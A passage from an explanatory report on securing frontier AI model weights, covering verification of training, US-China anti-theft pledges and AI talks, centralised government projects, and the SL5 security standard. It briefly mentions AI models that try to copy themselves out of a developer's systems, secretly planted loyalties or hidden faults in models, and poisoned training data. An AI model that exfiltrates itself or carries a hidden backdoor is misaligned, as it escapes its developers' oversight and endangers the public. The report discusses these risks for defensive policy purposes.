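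| Monitors built into chips | How the owner uses each chip | Two to five years away, if it must resist states |
| AI inspectors | Only whether the site complies | Speculative |

An operator could store a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and data at regular intervals so that inspectors could repeat its work. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, but it doesn't reveal their contents. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random and redo the work on a computer at the site, so the weights would never leave the building. A result that matched the stored fingerprint would confirm the operator's declaration. If an operator used 1 per cent of the intervals for forbidden training, checking 300 intervals at random would catch it about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

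This method has practical problems. Repeating a large computation may not give exactly the same result, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences without allowing ones that could hide cheating. Both sides would have to trust the computer that does the checking. The method also can't provide any information about chips that the operator never declared.

The estimate of two to five years for built-in monitors dates from 2024, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025. They think states could add monitors to existing chips in a further one to two years if the states already knew where the chips were. Until then, Scher and colleagues expect owners could get around remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

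Arms control experts have looked for ways to limit what inspectors learn. Under a 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors stayed outside certain factories and weighed or X-rayed vehicles large enough to carry a missile. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on devices that would measure secret nuclear material and show only whether it passed the test. No treaty has used those devices, which suggests that building an instrument both sides trust can take more than a few years.

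However, one device might serve both secrecy and verification. Article VII would let the technical body limit how fast data moves between a group of chips and the rest of a data centre, so that inspectors can tell ordinary use from training. RAND recommends a similar limit to slow thieves.

MIRI's draft agreement requires every member of its Executive Council to consent to a surprise inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites.

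### What happened when China and America agreed not to steal?

States could also promise not to steal weights. The closest precedent is from 25 September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". It left both countries free to spy on each other's governments and armed forces. The two countries also set up a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime, but no inspections.

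China made a similar promise to Britain in October. In November, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, declared that no country should hack companies to steal their secrets for commercial gain. These were political statements rather than treaties.

In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that known break-ins by 72 groups it tracked and linked to China had dropped by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it.

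American pressure is one explanation, since the United States charged five Chinese military hackers in May 2014 and threatened sanctions before Xi's visit in 2015. Another explanation is that Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which would have stopped officers from hacking companies for private profit. China may also have handed the work to more skilled hackers in its civilian intelligence service, whose break-ins FireEye was less likely to notice. All three explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the public figures how much each contributed.

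The improvement didn't last. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts on seven American technology and drug companies within about three weeks of the agreement. By November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had broken its promise. The following month, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing companies' secrets for China's civilian intelligence service. China denied the accusations.

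So the 2015 promise may have helped for two or three years, while China believed that the United States would punish violations. That is a modest result, but two or three years would be a long time in AI.

### Why is frontier AI a harder case?

The 2015 promise depended on telling commercial theft from ordinary spying. That is easier with a solar panel design than with an AI model, because the same weights can be used to write advertisements, find flaws in an enemy's networks and speed up research on the next model. The 2015 wording allowed theft for defence, so a state could claim that purpose and later share the stolen weights with its companies.

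Both governments would also want to keep spying on each other's AI projects. MAIM depends on such spying, and the MIRI draft protects some of it. A ban on all intrusion would therefore remove one of the few ways to check other promises about AI.

A partial reduction in theft also helps less with model weights, because a single success can be enough. By contrast, if hackers steal from a tenth as many companies, most companies are better off. Suppose spies make 60 attempts a month to steal a model, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. They would almost certainly succeed within a year. If a promise cut the attempts to six a month, they would still have about an even chance of succeeding in a year (1 − 0.99⁷²).

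America would also gain more than China from an agreement, because it has better models and so more to lose from theft. China would probably want something in return, such as chips.

A narrower promise might last longer. Each state could agree not to pass frontier weights to anyone else, however it got them, and to guard its copies against criminals. The nuclear powers made a similar promise in 1968, when they agreed not to transfer their weapons to any other country. Such a promise wouldn't protect the leading state's advantage, but neither side would have to give up spying or admit that it had stolen anything, and both have reason to fear terrorists getting hold of a model.

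### What are the two governments discussing now?

The Trump administration has mentioned this shared interest. After Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He didn't explain how. Later public descriptions of the talks have mostly been about accidents.

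Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks in November, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. They did not fully agree on what to call the subject. The White House claimed that both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

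Bessent gave more detail in a speech on the talks in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Each side would promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and they would exchange advice on testing models before release and keeping people in control.

The channel doesn't yet have public rules about what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Model thefts would be awkward to report. America would be unlikely to tell China about a theft it suspected China of committing, and even a warning that criminals had a model would reveal that a developer's defences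 had failed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Public reports don't show whether officials also held the separate round of talks planned for November.

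The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The scandal gave Trump and Xi an obvious occasion to discuss espionage, but Bessent said it didn't come up, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

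The published topics of the AI dialogue include neither weight theft nor distillation, but American officials have raised distillation elsewhere. According to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, they told Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

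China publicly rejects the accusations. After American agencies named six Chinese companies in September, its commerce ministry called the charges groundless and threatened countermeasures if America punished Chinese companies. The ministry also pointed out that American companies distil Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman who hadn't read the American reports but credited China's progress to its own science and to open cooperation. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations politically motivated, in Sputnik's *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026).

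China's reply doesn't address the American complaint about fraudulent accounts, and learning from a model its owner has published is different from breaking another company's terms of use. Because the accusations are about distillation, China's denials are no evidence about whether its spies have copied weights.

The two sides could still agree on a rule about distillation. The commerce ministry mentioned the planned AI dialogue in the same statement and offered "constructive and professional discussions". NDTV also reports that Chinese developers have asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers. A rule against fake accounts would be easier to define than one against distillation in general, and developers could check their own records for violations. A ban on weight theft would be harder to enforce because skilled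 thieves leave little evidence.

A broader treaty looks unlikely for now. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

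## Should governments centralise AI development to protect it?

A treaty against theft looks a long way off, but a government can protect its own country's AI developers without one. The most drastic way would be to merge the leading developers into a single government-controlled project.

### What security would a government project add?

In *IV. The Project*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. Cloud companies, AI developers and the government could form a joint venture, with contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. He doesn't think the developers' staff would need to become government employees, but a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

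Centralising AI development would leave spies with fewer networks and buildings to attack. The government could also provide protection that no company can buy. It can check job applicants against intelligence files, learn from its own spies whom a foreign service has recruited, and defend a data centre against an armed attack. Aschenbrenner would add constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, and rooms sealed against eavesdropping. He doubts any private company could keep Chinese spies out if the weights became their top target, and concludes that "security alone is sufficient" to require a government project.

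*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American developer. Nobody has published proof of this, and spies inside a company may not have stolen its weights. The report also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

The best-known official call for a national AI project was about speed. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI its top recommendation, the government technology site MeriTalk reported. According to *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), the commission wanted broad authority to sign contracts with private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so it wasn't asking for nationalisation.

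Governments have a mixed record of keeping secrets. The original Manhattan Project lost the design of the plutonium bomb even though it housed its scientists behind fences. The NSA lost its own hacking tools, and in 2015 hackers took records from the federal personnel office that included background checks on people with access to secrets. Contractors have lost secrets too. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers to steal data on American military aircraft, including Boeing's C-17 transport plane. These cases are a biased sample, because successfully kept secrets don't make the news. Still, they give reason to expect that government control would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it.

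### Would one project be harder to rob?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, accepts that a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more resources to protect them. But the project would also be a more tempting target, and rivals might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects compare. It treats every attempt at theft as independent.

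| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Three companies protecting themselves (30% each) | 66% |
| Three companies with government help (10% each) | 27% |
| One project with the same help, attacked as often as one company | 10% |
| One project with the same help, attacked as often as all three together | 27% |

Most of the improvement comes from the government's help, which it could also give to three separate companies. The merger reduces the risk further only if spies don't redirect all their efforts to the new project. A theft from the merged project would probably also do more damage, because it would hold the combined work of all three companies.

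In the comments on the research note, readers challenged the idea that a central project would face stronger attacks. One argued that a fair comparison should hold the AI's capability constant. A model of a given ability is worth the same to a thief whoever owns it, the reader said, so better security at a central project would lower the risk. A co-author replied that the merger itself would convince China that AI was decisive and that America meant to dominate, so China would try harder to steal a model of the same ability. The reader found this plausible.

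This reply is weaker now than it was in 2024. The American and Chinese leaders have since discussed advanced AI at several summits, so China would learn less from a merger about how seriously America takes the technology. A merger could still make America's intentions look more hostile.

The exchange also covered attack surface, meaning all the places where an intruder might get in. The research note warns that one very large project could have more of it than several small ones. In the author's example, three companies with 100 employees each become a project with 1,000, because the government adds money and people in order to beat China. If each employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 26 to 63 per cent. Vetting would have to cut the risk per person by 70 per cent just to make up for the extra staff. (The risk per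 person is invented.)

Another objection was that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. The author answered that each project needs to be secure enough, not as secure as a single project would be, and expected that the US government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects. This is a guess by someone who claims no expertise in security, and that same year RAND considered SL5 impossible for anyone. But the critics gave no strong reason why the government could protect one project and not three. The most likely reason would be a shortage of skilled security staff.

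Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have the strongest motive.

### What would a merger do to racing and political power?

A merger would end most of the racing between American companies, and pooling their chips could widen the country's lead. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow America down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the project. A government that had merged its developers to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead. However, one reader noted that a single project could more easily stop to investigate a worrying result, because it would have no domestic competitor to fear.

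Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain. With one project, fewer independent experts could expose wrongdoing, such as someone secretly training the model to be loyal to a particular person. Stricter secrecy would make such abuse harder to discover.

Aschenbrenner shares this fear but favours government control. He thinks a chief executive in control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Elected governments already control armies that could seize power, and laws, courts and custom have long restrained them. Hadshar and Davidson answer that the checks on a central project would be policies its leaders could drop once they were powerful enough, whereas competition doesn't depend on leaders keeping their promises. Their argument is stronger while several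 developers have similar capabilities, as they do now. If one company pulled far ahead, competitors would no longer restrain it, and the case for public control would be stronger.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no side on centralisation but lists protections such a project would need. They include a board with legal power to approve or refuse new training runs, a protected way for staff to dissent, and a plan for responding if the weights are stolen. She also notes that the US president might be able to create a project without nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets the government control the supply of essential goods and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If the government took most of the chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the act would allow this.

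### What could a government do short of a merger?

| Option | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classified help, such as warnings, staff checks and test break-ins | Knowledge that companies can't get elsewhere | Companies can ignore it |
| Mandatory standards | Every competitor accepts the same delay | Companies may meet the rules on paper only |
| Shared secure data centres | Companies split the cost of guards and special hardware | One break-in could expose several companies' models |

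These options work better together. A warning does little for a company that won't slow down to act on it, and a standard such as SL4 is hard to enforce unless someone with a spy agency's skills tests the defences. Shared data centres are a good place for expensive protections, but each company's weights would need separate keys and administrators.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that governments seldom nationalise technologies that their armies depend on. Private companies developed electricity, steel and much of computing, and the state bought them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because model weights, unlike power stations, can be stolen by copying a file. Military aircraft are a closer match, since private companies build them under strict government security rules and spies have sometimes got past those rules.

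Hadshar and Davidson suggest some compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share slightly weaker models with companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train much more capable models. To stop one developer from dominating, they also suggest making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. However, each buyer would be another place where weights could be stolen.

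### What have governments done so far?

By late 2026 the American government had chosen voluntary cooperation for most developers and binding rules for its own suppliers. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, Lawfare reports. It also requires the Pentagon to set security rules for the AI it buys. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), these rules will cover model weights, source code and training methods, and contractors will have to comply. The law firm expects the rules to influence the wider market.

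About 19 months after the commission's recommendation, members of Congress proposed studying the idea. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June called for an assessment of a "highly secure" AGI project led by the Pentagon, including its chain of command and its defences against Chinese espionage. It also called for strategies to protect weights. A Senate bill, S. 4656, lists the theft of weights among the incidents it covers at companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon.

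The White House has mostly avoided compelling AI developers to cooperate. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the final order rules out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

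In September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers are controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes a promise to stop models from hacking other people's systems, but no specific promise to protect the models' weights. Auditors could still look at weight security if a company asked them to.

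On 4 October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations and is considering mandatory reporting of incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The force coordinates policy and won't build AI itself. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that in November the Justice Department added a task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters.

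Other authorities have relied more on general legal duties. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models. A California law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law specifies a security level such as SL4.

### Does treating AI as a national secret feed an arms race?

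Critics of Aschenbrenner worry about the consequences of governments treating AI developers as military assets. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his story of an inevitable race helps cause one, because officials who believe it will act on it. The essay draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to all humanity because they treated those threats as matters of national defence.

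Secrecy is the first step towards an arms race. A government that hides its AI project to protect it also hides its progress, so a cautious rival plans for the worst. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union concealed how few long-range missiles it had, and some American forecasters predicted it would have hundreds within a few years. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. America still deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the years that followed.

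Secrecy also shuts out people who might notice mistakes. Outside researchers can't test a hidden model, and developers in different countries can't easily warn each other about a dangerous fault. Some of this secrecy already exists without a central project. The June executive order uses classified thresholds to decide which models it covers. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the government still hadn't published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it applied to.

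Finally, officials may come to see slowing down as defeat. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He argues that giving them up gains a country very little, because AI capabilities spread so fast that a lead lasts only months. Security against theft complicates his argument, however, because fear of China has also produced some of the few binding AI rules in America, including the Pentagon's requirements for protecting weights.

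Supporters of stronger security can reply that espionage is already happening, whether or not anyone declares a race. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that Clayton called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" after prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device, though he didn't say that a state was behind that case. If he is right, leaving weights poorly guarded wouldn't prevent an arms race, and the models would go to whoever stole them first.

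Protecting weights also doesn't require hiding what the model can do. A developer can restrict access to the files, limit outgoing data and vet its staff while still publishing test results, reporting accidents and letting outsiders query the model. A rival would then know roughly how capable the model was without having a copy. A visible merger of developers under military command is much more likely to alarm that rival than better security at several private companies.

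This separation is harder for algorithmic secrets. Safety researchers often have to explain how they trained a model before anyone can check their results, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report partly because it might have helped competitors. A government that wanted to protect training methods as strictly as weights would have to give up more outside scrutiny. It could limit the loss by still publishing what its models can do and how they fail.

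## How high should lab security rank among safety priorities?

Security competes for money, staff and political attention with three other kinds of safety work. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, safeguards limit misuse, and governance covers laws, outside testing and treaties. A funder choosing a grant or an engineer choosing a job has to ask how much harm each kind of work would prevent, how tractable the problem is, and whether someone else would pay for the work anyway.

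| Kind of work | Harm it averts | Tractability | Who already pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Misuse or careless use by thieves | Mostly known methods, but slow to build | Developers, up to about SL3 |
| Alignment research | Harm from a model with the wrong goals | Needs scientific progress | Developers and charities |
| Misuse safeguards | Misuse by customers | Good on the developer's own service, poor once the weights are out | Developers, to protect their business |
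| Governance | Recklessness or abuse of power by developers | Depends on politics | Governments and charities |

Some people in AI safety argue that if the leading developer can't keep its most dangerous models away from careless groups, almost nothing else matters. Critics reply that a developer could also cause a disaster with its own model, even if nobody steals it.

Both sides can be right, because a good outcome requires both the developer and any thief to avoid disaster. Suppose the developer has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one, and there is a 60 per cent chance that no thief causes one. The chance that both go well is 54 per cent. Raising the chance of no disaster from theft by ten percentage points would add nine points to that, while raising the developer's chance by ten would add six. If the developer's chance were only 40 per cent and the chance of no disaster from theft were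 90 per cent, the same improvement would add four points for theft and nine for the developer. So security helps most when the developer is otherwise likely to succeed. This calculation slightly understates the value of alignment research, since good goals trained into the weights might survive in a stolen copy.

### What would it take to reach SL5?

In his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish called security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because it needs no new fundamental science. But he guessed that SL5 would cost a developer about a third of its budget and cited RAND's suggestion that some of the research might take five years, though he was unsure of both figures.

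The most detailed plan since then comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. About 100 engineers and specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies do its technical work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft standard. It is meant to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft deals first with what takes longest, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

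Under the draft, a developer would keep its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Only code that the developer had tested and signed could run there. A limit on outgoing data, like the one RAND recommends, would force staff to move large amounts of data between enclaves by carrying it on encrypted disks. Anyone entering the secure area would need the highest internal clearance or an escort, and two cleared people would always have to be present.

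The draft also casts doubt on part of Ladish's claim about science. Its version of SL5 covers tampering as well as theft, and Thiergart and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker. They think doing so will take a research breakthrough. The remaining obstacles to preventing theft alone look more like engineering problems. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to keep a model's data isolated, and redesigning a chip takes years. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether companies can vet their staff well enough without the government.

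Other estimates vary widely. In May 2025, Thiergart wrote in *Security* that the industry needed SL5 within one to two years and had probably started about three years late. Members of the RAND team that defined the security levels proposed a national programme in a piece published by IFP.

| Source | Date | Estimate or target for SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ladish | February 2024 | Perhaps five years of research and a third of a developer's budget |
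| Dean | April 2025 | 12 months from SL3, with top-priority government help |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Needed within one to two years |
| IFP | Undated | Two to three years of national effort, and tens of billions of dollars for full-scale secure data centres |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | Option available by 2028 or 2029 |

Five years from Ladish's talk would be February 2029, so the task force's target is barely earlier than RAND's estimate. The target is also a goal, not a forecast. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI automates AI research. According to the draft standard, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A developer that gained the option to activate SL5 at the end of 2028 and took six months to do so would not be ready until mid-2029.

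### Why don't developers just pay for it?

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the main drawback of security is lost speed rather than expense. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he calls a 50 per cent slowdown untenable for a company acting alone, though he expects most individual measures to slow a company far less. Even a one-third slowdown, if that resulted from spending a third of the budget on security, would erase a developer's two-month lead in six months over a competitor that used to move at the same speed.

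The benefits of lab security also go mostly to people outside the company. Brundage points out in *Why Security Comes First* that it is hard to penalise a company for a theft that stays secret. IFP's proposal gives the example of a foreign state that hides a fault in a model for use in a war, which wouldn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime.

Ladish thought companies had enough reason to reach SL3, and in some cases SL4, but not SL5. Their behaviour since fits this fairly well. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time staff in 2022 to a few dozen people by the time of his talk. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, which GovAI describes as an attempt to reach unprecedented security. But Greenblatt complained in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that the company had narrowed its ASL-3 requirements on theft by insiders only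 about a week before announcing its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic called the change minor.

This is the best argument for outside funders to work on security. Developers already pay for the basics, so extra money does the most good when spent on the expensive top levels of security or on tools that every company can share. NIST, the American standards agency, is already writing security guidelines for AI systems that cover weights.

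### What is the case for a lower rank?

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so protecting most closed models prevents little harm. Brundage answers that some weights will always be worth protecting, and that deciding to develop strong protections is separate from deciding to use them on every model. This justifies research into SL5 but not its use for every chatbot.

Protecting weights also does little to protect algorithmic secrets. Dean assumes that a spy would need to copy two terabytes to steal a model but only about a kilobyte to steal a month's most useful insights. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to stop the theft of a model would still let those insights through. Brundage would accept many such leaks, because secrets are useful only to someone with the chips to exploit them. But China has enough chips to train its own models.

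Strict security might slow safety research more than capability research. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains that much safety work consists of testing how the most capable available model behaves. Strict security would limit who could do this and which experiments they could run. If it slowed capability research by 20 per cent and safety research by 40 per cent, the developer would take 1.25 times as long to build a dangerous model, but by then would have done only three-quarters as much safety work (0.6 × 1.25) as it would have without strict security.

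Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on weights, expects less disruption. He told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that most work at a developer doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so SL5 rules would bind only small groups. The draft standard similarly lets researchers run experiments outside the enclaves under looser rules. However, it lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as work that needs direct access, so some safety researchers would face the tightest restrictions. The Apollo researcher still considers this a small sacrifice for protecting a technology that could cause extreme harm.

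The draft standard calls for intensive monitoring of the staff with the most sensitive access, and for restrictions that continue after they leave the company. These measures might make an employee who found a dangerous fault more afraid to report it. Outsiders could also lose access, and companies might keep more models to themselves. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues that society gets less warning and less scrutiny when companies do that.

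Letting outsiders query the model without giving them its files would reduce these drawbacks. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) pairs security with a duty to tell the developer's home government quickly about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. This duty would work better if the law protected employees who report a risk their company has hidden.

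The most serious objection is that the developer may be more dangerous than any thief. Security still helps if the danger is that the developer's model has the wrong goals. The draft standard notes that defences against spies overlap substantially with defences against a model that tries to copy itself out, and Thiergart wants developers to treat AI models as a new kind of insider threat. She doesn't believe anyone could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but thinks containment could buy time to find a better solution.

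Security can't stop a developer's leaders from abusing their power, and it could make that danger worse by ensuring that nobody else has an equally good model. Only governance can address this danger, through courts, regulators or independent boards. *Peter Jordan's Quick Takes* adds that better security might encourage racing, but accepts that worries about misuse make the case for security much stronger.

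### Who puts security first?

Brundage gives the clearest ranking. Shortly before President Trump's second term began, he called security the highest priority in AI policy, even more urgent than safety. His main reason is that a reasonably safe model can help researchers make the next one safer, but secure chips, buildings and staff clearances take longer to arrange than the time between models. This argument is convincing for physical defences but weaker for software, because AI can also help engineers find and fix flaws in code.

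METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends that developers prioritise securing their weights before building even more powerful models. That puts security ahead of new capabilities, but not necessarily ahead of other safety work, since METR also asks for earlier testing and monitoring of internal use. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* likewise lists security as one of four minimum measures.

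Spending would be better evidence of developers' priorities than statements, but little information about it is available. Anthropic's roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, but no leading developer seems to publish how it divides its budget between them. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes a course in which trainees work with frontier developers on cheaper SL5 designs.

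### Which assumptions decide the rank?

| Assumption | Security ranks higher | Security ranks lower |
|---|---|---|
| Time until AI automates AI research | Three to five years, enough to build SL5 | About a year, too short for SL5 |
| Leader's advantage over models anyone can get | Wide | Narrow |
| Main use of the best models | AI research | Serving customers |
| Trust in the leader | Much more than in the thief | No more than in the thief |

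Short timelines make security more urgent but leave less time to build it. Someone who expects automated AI research within a year can't wait for new chips and buildings, and should favour quick measures such as giving fewer people access to the weights. The Apollo researcher thinks such partial security is still worthwhile, because stopping everyone except the top spy agencies reduces the number of dangerous actors who have the weights.

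A narrow lead limits what even perfect security can achieve. In the Apollo researcher's short-timeline scenario, other companies build equally powerful AI within a year of the leader, even if nobody steals the leader's model. Security then preserves the lead for less than a year, and its value depends on whether governments or developers use that time to make the technology safer or stop it from spreading.

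In late 2026 AI does a growing share of AI research, and the leading developers are only months ahead. That favours starting now on the slowest parts of SL5, such as chips, buildings and vetting. As IFP argues, developing these options doesn't slow AI research until someone decides to use them. The work is short of security engineers, chip designers and people who know how to catch spies, so this isn't a reason for most people who already work on alignment to change jobs.
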